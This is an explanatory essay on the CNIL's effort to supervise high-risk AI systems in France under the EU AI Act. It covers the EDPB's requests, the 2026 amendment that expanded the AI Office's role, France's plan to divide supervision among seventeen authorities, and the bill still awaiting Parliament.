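# The CNIL's bid to supervise high-risk AI in France under the EU AI Act

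## What a market surveillance authority does and who may be one

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is the independent authority that enforces data protection law in France, mainly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2024 it has also sought to supervise many of the AI systems that EU law treats as high-risk.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024 and leaves most of the choice of supervisors to national governments. In July 2024 the CNIL and its European counterparts asked those governments to choose data protection authorities, and in September 2025 the French government proposed giving the CNIL a large share of the work. The role is called "market surveillance authority", a term from a branch of law that has little to do with privacy.

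The Act grades AI systems by risk, and the CNIL's Q&A *Entry into force of the European AI Regulation* (2024) describes four levels. Practices at the top level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, are banned. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements on testing, documentation and risk management. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device or a toy (Annex I), or if it has a sensitive use in one of eight areas (Annex III): biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Chatbots and content generators have transparency duties. All other systems, which make up most AI in use, have no specific duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as large language models,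 because they can serve too many purposes to fit any one level.

### Market surveillance

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs market surveillance for many kinds of goods, defines it as the work authorities do "to ensure that products comply with the requirements" of EU product law and to protect the public interests that law covers, such as health, safety and consumer protection. For example, an inspector who has a dangerous toy removed from shops is doing market surveillance.

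Most of this work happens after a product has gone on sale. Authorities choose what to check according to risk, weighing the likely hazards, the firm's record and any complaints. They start with the paperwork and move on to physical or laboratory tests where appropriate. If a product falls short, the firm must correct it, and if the firm does nothing, the authority acts. A withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall brings back units that users already have. When an authority in one member state finds a product non-compliant, authorities elsewhere in the EU must presume the same, unless one of them has investigated and concluded otherwise.

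Article 74 of the AI Act extends this regime to software. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 74*, "product" covers every AI system within the Act's scope, and "economic operator" covers every party the Act binds. Ordinary product law deals with those who make, import and sell goods, but the AI Act also binds "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system in their work. A market surveillance authority can therefore pursue an employer or a hospital as well as a software company.

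Its powers over AI systems are these:

- It can request information, open investigations and carry out inspections, some of them remotely.
- It can obtain from the provider full access to the documentation of a high-risk system and to the datasets used to train, validate and test it, as far as its task requires.
- It can obtain the source code, but only on a reasoned request, only if it needs the code to judge conformity, and only once tests based on the data and documentation have run out or proved insufficient.
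- It can order corrections, and it can have a system withdrawn or recalled.
- It can impose fines. The ceiling is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties.

Anyone can lodge a complaint with the authority, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The Commission expects these complaints to be important for enforcement.

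Much of this would be new to a data protection authority. Under the GDPR, it examines how an organisation uses personal data and can order it to change or stop. As a market surveillance authority, it would examine the product itself, including its accuracy and robustness, and could recall it from every customer at once. It could do both even if the product used no personal data.

### One CV-sorting tool and four bodies

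Three other kinds of body have a say over AI systems, and an example helps to tell them apart. Suppose a software company sells a French employer a tool that ranks job applications, built on an unrelated developer's general-purpose language model. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so the tool is high-risk. CVs are personal data, so the GDPR applies as well, and the CNIL gives automatic CV sorting as its example of a case under both laws. Under the AI Act, the software company is the "provider" and the employer is the "deployer". Suppose also that the high-risk duties, which start to apply in December 2027, are already in force.

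The market surveillance authority would start with the provider. It could demand the technical documentation and the datasets used to develop the tool, and the source code if it could not settle the question with those. It could then order the provider to correct the ranking, take the tool off the market or pay a fine. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the tool. The authority could ask how the employer does this and fine it for failing to. It could not demand the training data from the employer, because the duty to give access to datasets falls on providers.

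In its existing role as a data protection authority, the CNIL can act without first finding that the tool is high-risk. It would usually target the employer, which is responsible under the GDPR for the decision to run candidates' CVs through the software. The CNIL could ask for the legal basis, the information given to candidates and the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks to people that the GDPR requires for sensitive processing. It could ask the software company similar questions if that company used real CVs to develop the tool. It can issue a formal notice that limits or halts the processing, and it can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. It can supervise the model's developer directly if that company has its main establishment in France, as Mistral AI does. The CNIL says Ireland's data protection authority has that role for OpenAI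 and Google.

Article 77 of the Act requires each government to list its fundamental-rights authorities. The Hungarian data protection blogger poklaszlo (2024), in *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level*, records three for France: the CNIL, the DGCCRF (the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control) and the Défenseur des droits, the national ombudsman, who also handles discrimination. Suppose a rejected candidate tells the Défenseur that a hiring tool marks women down. Under the original wording, in the European Commission's *Article 77*, the Défenseur could demand the AI Act documentation directly and had only to inform the market surveillance authority. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law of July 2026, the Défenseur must instead ask that authority for the documentation, which it supplies after obtaining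 it, where necessary, from the provider or the employer. If the documentation does not settle the matter, the Défenseur can ask the same authority to organise a technical test of the tool. The Défenseur keeps any power under other laws to question the employer directly, but cannot order a correction, a withdrawal or a fine under the AI Act.

This amendment gave the CNIL more to gain from its bid. The CNIL is on the Article 77 list whether or not the bid succeeds. Before July 2026, being on the list let it obtain the documentation of Annex III systems directly. It now has to go through the relevant market surveillance authority, unless it is that authority or can rely on its GDPR powers.

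The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the model on which the tool is built. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information from the model's developer, obtain access to the model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In this example, it has no authority over the software company or the employer.

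If the model's developer sells the CV tool itself, or a company in the same group does, the European Union's amending law makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of the tool's provider. The employer, as an unrelated customer, stays under national supervision. A national authority that suspects the provider of a breach can only send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act. The law exempts some systems from this rule, including those in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Recruitment tools are not exempt. So the more finished applications model developers sell, the more of the high-risk field the AI Office will supervise, whatever national governments decide.

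### What the Act fixes and what it leaves to governments

For the systems that remain under other supervisors, the Act settles some appointments and leaves others open.

| AI systems | Who supervises under the Act | Room for the government |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in Annex I products | The authority that already supervises the product | May name another authority, if it ensures coordination |
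| High-risk systems of regulated financial firms, in direct connection with financial services | The firm's financial supervisor | May name another authority, if it ensures coordination |
| Systems of EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) | None |
| High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and borders, justice and democratic processes, including biometrics for those purposes | A data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions | A choice between the two |
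| All other Annex III systems | No named authority | Free choice |

In France, the product rule means, for example, that the medicines agency ANSM would check AI in medical devices. The financial rule, in Article 74(6), covers only AI directly connected with a financial service. A bank's financial supervisor therefore oversees the AI the bank uses to score loan applicants but, on the wording of the article, not the tool it uses to sort CVs.

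Article 74(8) matters most to the CNIL because it is the only provision in the Act that names national data protection authorities as market surveillance authorities. For the sensitive public uses in the table, member states must designate "either the competent data protection supervisory authorities" or "any other authority designated pursuant to the same conditions". Those conditions, set out in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU law on data protection in police and criminal justice work, require the authority to be completely independent from outside influence, to have adequate resources and its own staff, and to have its members appointed through a transparent procedure. A directorate inside a ministry could not qualify, but another independent authority could, whether it already exists or is created on the same model.

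The article therefore puts data protection authorities in a strong position to be chosen but does not reserve the role for them. The CNIL wrote in 2024 that the Act mentions them for "a large number of high-risk AI systems". That is fair, since the provision covers three of the eight Annex III areas and part of a fourth. But it leaves out employment, education and essential services, where algorithms are likely to be used to assess far more people than in courts or at borders. Even in the areas it covers, surveillance must not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

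For everything else, a government may appoint "any kind of public entity", according to recital 153, as quoted by poklaszlo. The European Commission's *Article 70*, the consolidated text of the rule on national authorities, requires each state to have at least one market surveillance authority. The authority must work independently and impartially and have enough permanent staff with expertise that ranges from AI and cybersecurity to data protection, fundamental rights and product standards. A state with several authorities must make one of them the single point of contact, which represents the country to the public and to EU bodies on the AI Act.

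Governments have used this freedom in very different ways. In April 2026 the European Commission's list of single points of contact had names for eight of the 27 member states and none for France. Three of the eight choices were still awaiting final adoption at home. Italy had put forward its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection centre, Spain a new agency for AI and Ireland a government minister. Only Luxembourg had chosen its data protection authority.

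### The deadlines

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and the Commission can open infringement proceedings against those that did not. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing, or had announced a choice without putting it into law.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The European Union's amending law postponed the Annex III date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I date by a year, to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in its preamble are the late arrival of technical standards and guidance and "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities".

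Market surveillance authorities have other rules to enforce in the meantime. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and national authorities and the AI Office began enforcing them, along with most of the transparency duties, on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission warned in the same notice that enforcement would depend on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them adequate resources.

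When the high-risk duties take effect, they will not apply to every system in use. A CV-sorting tool that goes on sale before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption is temporary, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

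## What the CNIL and its counterparts asked for, and their reasons

On 16 July 2024, four days after the AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a statement on who should enforce it. The EU's data protection authorities, including the CNIL, agree common positions through the EDPB. In June 2021, while the Act was still a proposal, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had already called for national data protection authorities to have a prominent role. By July 2024, governments had about a year left to choose their supervisors. Some had already chosen, and the Board conceded that parts of its advice might not suit them.

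The CNIL presented the statement on 18 July 2024 in a notice titled *AI Act: Data Protection Authorities want to be in charge of high-risk systems*.

### Four requests of unequal strength

The CNIL's notice lists four requests, some of them worded more firmly than in the official French text of the EDPB's statement, *Déclaration 3/2024 sur le rôle des autorités chargées de la protection* (2024).

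| Role | What the EDPB recommended | How the CNIL reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising high-risk systems for law enforcement, borders, justice and democratic processes, including biometrics for those purposes | Governments should designate data protection authorities | The same, "as already suggested in the AI Act" |
| Supervising other high-risk systems | Governments should consider designating them for other Annex III systems, especially where the use of personal data may affect people's rights, but not where the Act already names a supervisor, as in finance | Governments should designate them for other high-risk systems that may affect people's rights |
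| Single point of contact | Data protection authorities that become market surveillance authorities should have this role | Data protection authorities should have this role |
| Cooperation | Clear procedures between all the authorities concerned, and proper cooperation with the AI Office | The same |

"Already suggested" is a generous reading of Article 74(8), because designating another independent authority would also satisfy it. The EDPB's full text includes that alternative. The CNIL's notice omits it, although it does say that each member state chooses its authorities. The request also covers less biometric technology than it may seem to. For example, emotion-recognition software that a call centre uses on its customers is high-risk, but it falls under the weaker request in the next row because it does not involve police, borders, courts or elections.

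That weaker request covers recruitment, education and essential services. The EDPB asked governments only to "consider" the appointment, after hearing the national authority's views. It made no request about Annex I products. The CNIL's version omits the word "consider", the limit to Annex III and the exception for finance. Each omission broadens the request, though the notice's brevity may explain them. Taken literally, the CNIL's version would extend to a medical device that processes patients' data.

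The EDPB's argument for making data protection authorities the single point of contact is weak. It reasoned that the Act reserves this role for a market surveillance authority, so data protection authorities with that status should have it. But that status only makes them eligible, along with every other market surveillance authority in the country. The EDPB also said the choice would unify the approach across sectors, which is plausible where the data protection authority supervises most of them. It did not ask for these authorities to hold the national seat on the European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, and accepted that someone else might.

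The request for cooperation was the easiest to grant, because cooperation makes sense whichever authorities supervise AI. The EDPB linked it to the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties, which the Court of Justice applied in 2023 to a German competition authority that had examined Meta's use of personal data. The EDPB also told governments that new tasks would require more staff and money.

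### Expertise and independence

The EDPB's case starts from its members' experience with AI. By 2024 they had published guidance on it, given opinions on impact assessments, opened investigations and sometimes imposed penalties. The CNIL had punished the building of a facial recognition database from scraped images, a practice the AI Act now bans. It had a department of AI specialists and ranked itself "among the most advanced authorities on the subject". It has since reported, in *Décisions automatisées : sanction de près de 825 millions d’euros*, a penalty of nearly €825 million against Uber over automated decisions. The CNIL also says it maintains a tool that traces how open-source AI models derive from one another.

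Most of this experience concerns AI as a use of personal data, and the EDPB's claim reflected that. It wrote that its members are competent in many of the fields the Act requires of a supervisor, such as data processing, data security and the assessment of risks to fundamental rights. Its examples did not include product standards or physical safety. With a CV-sorting tool, a data protection authority knows how to check whether candidates were properly informed and whether the employer had a legal basis for processing their data. Judging whether the software company measured its error rates on a suitable test set requires a different skill. The CNIL has also been doing technical work of this kind, helping since January 2024 to draft the European standards that will turn the Act's requirements into technical detail.

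Data protection authorities have a sound but partial claim to expertise. Their gaps weaken that claim less because any other candidate would have gaps too. A telecoms or product-safety regulator would probably know more about testing but less about discrimination or privacy, which are the main dangers in most Annex III uses.

Independence is a stronger argument. In the EDPB's press release, deputy chair Irene Loizidou Nicolaidou gave "full independence" as a reason why data protection authorities suit the role. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and its treaties guarantee that independence, so a government cannot remove it by ordinary legislation. In policing and border control, the state itself uses the AI system, and a ministry inspecting its own software would have a conflict of interest.

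This argument counts more against ministries than for data protection authorities, because another independent regulator would do as well, and the Act already requires one in these areas. It has more practical value for welfare offices and state schools, which also use high-risk systems. There, a government may appoint a directorate that answers to a minister, provided that it supervises impartially. Someone who distrusts that arrangement has a good reason to prefer the CNIL.

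Others have asked for independence for its own sake. A letter led by the European consumer organisation BEUC urged the European Commission to secure independent market surveillance authorities, according to *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* by CAIDP, one of the signatories. When private employers use AI tools, the state's conflict of interest largely disappears, so the case for a data protection authority needs other grounds.

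### Personal data and the case for one supervisor

Loizidou Nicolaidou's other reason was that "most AI systems involve processing of personal data". For high-risk systems, the EDPB pointed to Annex III, which mostly concerns decisions about individuals. A system that ranks applicants, marks exams or assesses asylum claims can hardly work without information about people.

In its July 2024 questions and answers, the CNIL wrote that high-risk systems fall under the GDPR "in many cases", with exceptions such as critical infrastructure, agricultural vehicles and lifts. Vehicles and lifts are Annex I products, which the EDPB had not asked for data protection authorities to supervise. Critical infrastructure is in Annex III, and the CNIL gives AI for managing a power plant as an example of a system covered by the AI Act but not the GDPR. A data protection authority would bring no special knowledge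 to supervising such a system. The EDPB's wording allows for this by giving priority to sectors where the processing of personal data may affect people's rights.

The CNIL will be involved in a case when an AI system processes personal data, but that alone does not mean it should lead the case, because the system can be faulty for reasons that have little to do with data protection. An exam-marking system might handle pupils' data lawfully and securely yet fail whenever handwriting is untidy. The GDPR does require personal data to be accurate, but the AI Act also requires testing, robustness and human oversight of the system itself.

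The EDPB justified that step on grounds of coherence. If one authority enforces both laws, companies deal with one office and are less likely to face contradictory decisions. The paperwork for the two laws also overlaps, so it would be wasteful for two authorities to review it separately. A provider's declaration that its system conforms to the AI Act must also cover compliance with the GDPR. Some organisations that use high-risk AI, mainly public bodies, must assess its effects on fundamental rights, and the CNIL says they can combine this with the data protection impact assessment in one document.

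Bias testing shows how the GDPR and the AI Act can conflict. To find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, its provider may need data on candidates' ethnic origin, which the GDPR protects with special strictness. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's amending law extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI. An authority concerned with discrimination might tell the provider to collect more of this data than a privacy authority would want. A single authority would have to give one answer, but it might not be a balanced one, since an institution built to limit the use of personal data may lean towards privacy.

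A single supervisor would still have to apply the GDPR and the AI Act as separate laws. The CNIL wrote that the two "do not regulate the same objects" and do not require the same approach. The GDPR sets general principles and leaves organisations to show how they meet them, while the AI Act relies on conformity assessments and technical standards. An employer could break the GDPR while using a tool that fully complies with the AI Act, and a provider could break the AI Act by selling a defective tool to an employer that complies with the GDPR. The CNIL would need to make separate findings under each law, even if the same staff handled both.

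Even with a single supervisor in France, a company could still answer to authorities in other countries. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a firm's main establishment leads on its cross-border processing. If the provider of the hiring tool were based in Dublin, the CNIL, as market surveillance authority, could inspect the product on the French market, while the Irish authority would lead on the provider's own cross-border use of personal data. Coherence improves most when both the provider and the employer are French.

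Critics of the bid can also appeal to coherence. In Germany, the data protection authorities had made the same demand as the EDPB. heise online's *AI Act* reported in July 2024 that other experts preferred the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, and later a new federal authority for digital matters. They argued that only this would produce "uniform supervisory density", meaning equally intensive supervision everywhere. A data protection authority can align the AI Act with the GDPR, while a general AI regulator can apply the Act consistently to products as different as hiring tools and power plants. No single appointment does both, because financial and product-safety supervisors keep some of the responsibility in either case. The choice depends on which inconsistency a government fears more, and for systems that judge individuals, conflict with the GDPR seems more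 likely.

EU legislators have since tried to reduce the problem without choosing between these models. The preamble to the 2026 amendment calls on authorities to avoid "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". The text adopted by Parliament and the Council of the European Union (2026) requires market surveillance authorities and fundamental-rights authorities to exchange information and help each other. If this cooperation works, it weakens the case for a common supervisor, but the duty is new, and authorities that cooperate in good faith can still disagree.

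### Generative AI and the AI Office

The CNIL claimed little power over generative AI. Its notice of 18 July 2024 does not mention the subject. In questions and answers published six days earlier, it left general-purpose models to the AI Office and kept only its GDPR power over developers based in France. That power matters because these models almost always learn from personal data, but the CNIL had it before the AI Act and would keep it if the bid failed.

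The EDPB went somewhat further, observing that the Act provided for no clear coordination between the AI Office and data protection authorities. It wrote that where a general-purpose model processes personal data, those authorities "cannot but be properly involved", as quoted in McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities*. It also wanted them involved in assessing the codes of practice that model developers can use to show they comply with the Act. The EDPB was asking for the authorities to be consulted, with the AI Office remaining in charge.

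The Commission responded by letter on 29 August 2024, at the request of its president, Ursula von der Leyen. EDPB chair Anu Talus replied on 6 November to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the Office. In *Response to the letter on European Data Protection Board (EDPB) statement*, Talus (2024) welcomed the Commission's interest in a coordinated approach and did not rebut any criticism, which suggests that the letter had not directly challenged the bid. She invited Sioli to the EDPB's December meeting, asked the Office to contribute to a forthcoming opinion on AI models and personal data, and offered to present that opinion to the AI Board in 2025. The EDPB had also begun guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, which Talus wanted to discuss with Sioli's team. By early 2026 the EDPB and the Commission were due to issue joint guidelines, according to Mondaq.

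The only point Talus pressed about the bid was the need to take "due account" of Article 74(8). The reply does not repeat the requests for other high-risk systems or for the single point of contact. The Commission could not have granted those requests, which were matters for national governments.

In 2024 the CNIL expected national authorities to share competence with the AI Office over high-risk general-purpose systems. The 2026 amendment then made the Office the sole supervisor of most applications that model developers sell themselves, and also gave it supervision of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* records that the change has applied since 2 August 2026.

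The new rule applies even to policing, where the data protection authorities had the strongest claim to supervise. As worded, the exemption for police and border authorities preserves national supervision only of systems that those authorities provide themselves. If a model developer sells an analysis tool to a police force, the AI Office supervises the developer and the national authority supervises the police. The CNIL could then examine how officers use the tool, but could not order the developer to correct it under the AI Act. The Office must warn the national authority before restricting or withdrawing a system on the national market, and national authorities must assist the Office's inspections.

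As a result, the role of single point of contact, one of the 2024 requests, became more valuable. A national authority that wants the AI Office to act against one of these providers must ask through its country's single point of contact, and the Office replies the same way. Whoever holds the role in France will see which French concerns about the large model developers reach the Office and how it responds.

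Data protection authorities tried to influence the change while it was still a proposal. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked legislators to define the AI Office's role clearly in the articles of the law and to make the EDPB an observer on the AI Board. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they also doubted whether the proposed duty of "active cooperation" would leave national authorities free to act independently, and wanted the articles to confirm the EDPS's sole authority over AI in EU institutions. Legislators set out the limits of the AI Office's competence in an article, but left the reference to the EDPS in the preamble and kept the duty to "cooperate actively". They also left the AI Board's membership unchanged, with the EDPS but not the EDPB as an observer.

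## What France chose, and what has become law

On 9 September 2025, five weeks after the deadline for naming its supervisors, the French government published a plan to divide supervision of the AI Act among seventeen existing authorities. The CNIL would have the largest share. A note below the government's table, reproduced by Edition Multimédia, makes the whole plan subject to Parliament's approval. Parliament had not approved it by early December 2026.

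The table breaks the Act into 34 "use cases". Nine come from Annex III, with justice and democratic processes counted separately. Twelve are product types from Annex I, eight are banned practices and five are transparency duties. The CNIL appears in 15 use cases, the DGCCRF in 14, and Arcom, the regulator of broadcasting and online platforms, in 7. The other 14 authorities mostly have one to three each, usually for products they already inspect.

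These totals are a crude measure, because one use case covers every hiring and staff-monitoring tool in the country while another covers cable cars. The number of use cases each authority would supervise alone is more telling. The CNIL would be the only supervisor in ten of its 15 use cases, the DGCCRF only for toys, and Arcom only for AI-written text that informs the public. The analysis *EU AI Act Implementation* warns that with so much shared supervision, the authorities will need a clear division of responsibilities to avoid duplicating each other's work.

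### The division of the high-risk uses

| Annex III area | Authority proposed | What the Act required |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | CNIL | For police, borders, justice and elections, a data protection authority or an equally independent body; otherwise a free choice |
| Critical infrastructure | Senior security officials of the economy and ecological transition ministries | Free choice |
| Education and vocational training | CNIL for education, DGCCRF for vocational training | Free choice |
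| Employment and management of workers | CNIL | Free choice |
| Essential private and public services | ACPR, the banking and insurance supervisor, for financial services provided by financial institutions; CNIL for the rest | Financial supervisor by default; otherwise a free choice |
| Law enforcement | CNIL | A data protection authority or an equally independent body |
| Migration and border control | CNIL | The same |
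| Justice | The Conseil d'État, the Cour de cassation and the Cour des comptes for systems that judicial authorities put into service or use; CNIL for the rest | The same, without interfering in judicial work |
| Democratic processes | CNIL and Arcom | The same |

France had to choose the CNIL, or a body just as independent, to supervise AI in policing and border control. It could have left employment, schools and welfare benefits to the ministries responsible. The government chose to accept an outside supervisor even in schools and welfare offices, where the state itself uses the software.

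It also gave the CNIL every high-risk biometric system, not only those for the sensitive public uses. If a call centre ran emotion-recognition software on its customers, the CNIL would check the software as a high-risk system and check that the call centre tells customers about it. Using the same software on the call centre's own staff would generally break one of the Act's bans, which the CNIL would also enforce.

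The scheme divides the bans and the transparency duties as follows.

| Practice or duty | Authority proposed |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| Ban on social scoring | DGCCRF and CNIL |
| Bans on predicting that a person will commit a crime, building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, inferring emotions at work or in education, sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data, and real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement | CNIL |
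| Transparency about chatbots, generated content and deepfakes | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| Labelling of AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Arcom |
| Transparency about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | CNIL |

The CNIL generally supervises AI systems whose danger lies in watching, classifying or identifying people, while the government chose its consumer-protection directorate and its media regulator for those that could deceive people. Generative AI therefore falls mostly outside the CNIL's share of supervision, but a deepfake of a real person still involves personal data, and the victim can complain to the CNIL under the GDPR.

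### Three cases at the boundaries

The ACPR would supervise a bank's use of AI to score loan applicants, because France kept the Act's default for finance. The CNIL would supervise the bank's CV-sorting tool and the software a local authority uses to decide who qualifies for a benefit.

It is less clear who would supervise a software company that sells the scoring tool to the bank. On one reading of the table, the CNIL would supervise the company, because it is not a financial institution, and the ACPR would supervise the bank's use of the tool. On another reading, the ACPR would supervise both, because the tool serves a financial service. In either case, the CNIL keeps its GDPR powers over the bank. A rejected applicant who wants to know how the bank reached an automated decision can still go to the CNIL, and the bank may have to explain the same score to two authorities. The EDPB had hoped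 to avoid this kind of duplication, though it had accepted an exception for finance.

The exception for vocational training is France's own. The Act puts education and vocational training in a single area and names no authority for either. Suppose a company sells the same exam-marking software to a lycée and to a private centre that trains adult electricians. The CNIL would supervise its use in the lycée and the DGCCRF its use in the training centre, although the software, the risk of an unfair mark and the personal data are the same. The likely reason is that adult training is a commercial market, where a consumer-protection authority already has a role. That is a reasonable basis for having the DGCCRF police misleading course advertisements, but a weaker one for having it check whether an algorithm marks fairly.

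The line will also be hard to draw, because France has vocational lycées and its apprentices split their time between a classroom and an employer. Software that assesses an apprentice could plausibly count as education, vocational training or the management of workers. The CNIL would supervise two of those categories and the DGCCRF the other.

The Act partly determines who supervises tools that help judges research the law or apply it to the facts, and France chose the rest. The Act forbids market surveillance from interfering with courts' judicial work, but it does not require courts to supervise themselves. France could have let the CNIL inspect the supplier's product but not the judges' use of it. Instead, the scheme assigns supervision of systems that judicial authorities put into service or use to the country's three highest courts, presumably each for its own branch: the Conseil d'État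 for administrative courts, the Cour de cassation for civil and criminal courts, and the Cour des comptes for financial courts. The CNIL would supervise the remaining systems, such as a high-risk tool that a private mediation service uses to settle disputes.

This arrangement protects judicial independence well but provides weak outside scrutiny, because the Conseil d'État could end up checking software that its own judges rely on. These courts are independent of the government, but a supervisor for this area also needs its own staff and resources, so the courts would probably need separate units.

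### What the CNIL got of what it had asked for

The EDPB's firmest request in 2024 concerned sensitive public uses of AI in policing, borders, justice and democratic processes. The CNIL gets policing and borders outright, shares democratic processes with Arcom, the media regulator, and does not get the tools that courts use. Sharing elections is a limited setback, because both bodies are independent and their duties under the EU's separate regulation on political advertising would have required them to work together on election campaigns anyway. But the table does not show how they divide the work, so a political party or software company could not tell from it which regulator to expect.

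For the other high-risk systems, the EDPB had asked governments only to "consider" its members, but France gave the CNIL more than this cautious wording suggested. The CNIL receives employment, most of education, biometrics outside the public sphere, and essential services other than finance, and its only real loss is vocational training. Critical infrastructure went to ministry officials and the twelve product categories to other authorities, but the EDPB had not pressed for its members to supervise either.

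The scheme also gives the CNIL a role in enforcing six of the eight bans, a subject that the four requests had not covered.

The role of single point of contact under Article 70(2) of the Act goes to the DGCCRF, not the CNIL, as Mondaq's *AI regulation distribution of responsibilities between French national authorities* confirms. The similar-sounding role of "single liaison office" goes to another directorate of the economy ministry, the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), which handles business policy. That role exists under the general EU law on market surveillance and covers all kinds of goods. The DGE also represents France on the European AI Board and handles what the scheme calls strategic coordination. The DGCCRF handles operational coordination and represents the French supervisors in the Board's working group on market surveillance. The DGE could not have been the single point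 of contact, since the Act reserves that role for a market surveillance authority and the DGE would supervise none of the 34 use cases.

Both coordinators therefore belong to the economy ministry. If the CNIL suspected that a large model developer was selling a discriminatory hiring tool, it would have to send its request for action to the AI Office through the DGCCRF. The scheme gives the DGCCRF no stated right to block such a request, but the CNIL, which asked for the role partly on grounds of independence, would still depend on a government department to represent it in Brussels. By contrast, the DGE's seat on the AI Board does not conflict with anything the EDPB had asked for.

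The remaining request, for clear cooperation procedures, has been partly met. The scheme names coordinators and provides for technical support from two state bodies, but it does not set out how authorities responsible for the same use case should divide the work on a file. In the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), its president, Marie-Laure Denis, wrote that cooperation between regulators needs robust procedures, and that these often "restent à construire" (have yet to be built).

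### What is law and what is still a plan

The CNIL has been formally designated under the AI Act for only one role, that of fundamental-rights authority. It holds this role because the government put it on its Article 77 list, so the role does not depend on the French bill. Poklaszlo's survey recorded the CNIL on that list in 2024, while the CNIL dates its official designation to 2025, but the difference has no practical effect.

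Market surveillance, by contrast, requires powers to investigate and punish, and the government has gone to Parliament for them. It is using the Ddadue bill, a now almost annual omnibus that adapts French law to a batch of EU texts. The government introduced one in November 2025, two months after publishing the scheme, but left the scheme out. According to the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), the summary of a committee's work on the bill, Article 24 stated only that AI systems are subject to the AI Act. That added nothing to the law, because an EU regulation applies in France without national legislation. But amendments in the French Parliament must have some connection with the bill, so Article 24 allowed the government to add the list of authorities later.

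On 4 February 2026 the Senate's economic affairs committee adopted the bill but said it was essential that the full Senate debate how the work would be split between Arcom, the CNIL, the DGE and the DGCCRF. In the debate on 17 February, recorded in the Sénat's *Adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne* (2026), the committee's rapporteur for digital matters, Marie-Lise Housseau, complained that the article had been a mere hook. She said part of the AI Act was already in force, but France could not implement it because it had not designated the competent authorities.

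By then the government had tabled amendments to fill the gap. As Housseau described them, they kept the September 2025 design, in which existing authorities would share the supervision, ministry directorates would take part, and the DGCCRF would coordinate. She found the system complex but coherent, and warned that coordination would take intense effort. Another part of the bill, Article 63, would authorise officials to record breaches of the AI Act alongside breaches of other product rules. Pascale Gruny, who reported on it for the social affairs committee, told the minister that these provisions worried employers and asked him to reassure them.

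The full chamber voted on the bill on 18 February (Sénat, 2026). The government had chosen the accelerated procedure, which normally means a single reading in each house. More than nine months later, Parliament had still not completed it.

The CNIL's annual report, published in May 2026, reflects this state of waiting. Denis wrote that the executive had given the CNIL four roles in AI regulation, "sous réserve de la confirmation du Parlement", meaning subject to confirmation by Parliament. They are:

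- to regulate algorithms that use personal data, as it already does;
- to check that no one uses banned AI systems;
- to raise the alarm as a fundamental-rights authority;
- to act as market surveillance authority for a large share of high-risk systems, notably in biometrics, employment, migration and law enforcement.

Only two of these roles, checking for banned systems and supervising high-risk ones, depend on Parliament, and Denis described both in the future tense. The CNIL's power over personal data comes from the GDPR and French data protection law, and its fundamental-rights role comes from Article 77. The bans have bound companies since February 2025, but no French law has yet given the CNIL the job of enforcing them. For now it can pursue a banned practice only as a breach of data protection law. That covers a good deal, such as a face database built from scraped photographs, but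 it does not let the CNIL impose the AI Act's higher fines.

The gap has grown more awkward since 2 August 2026, when national enforcement of the bans was due to begin. The rules on chatbots and deepfakes that Wery (2026) set out for businesses in *Intelligence artificielle* took effect the same day. They bind French companies whether or not France has a supervisor.

The delay also weakens the role the CNIL already has. As a fundamental-rights authority, it must now request documentation through the market surveillance authority. For a recruitment tool in France, that authority would be the CNIL itself, but Parliament has not yet appointed it. This has had little effect so far, because the high-risk duties do not start until December 2027 and providers do not have to have the documents yet.

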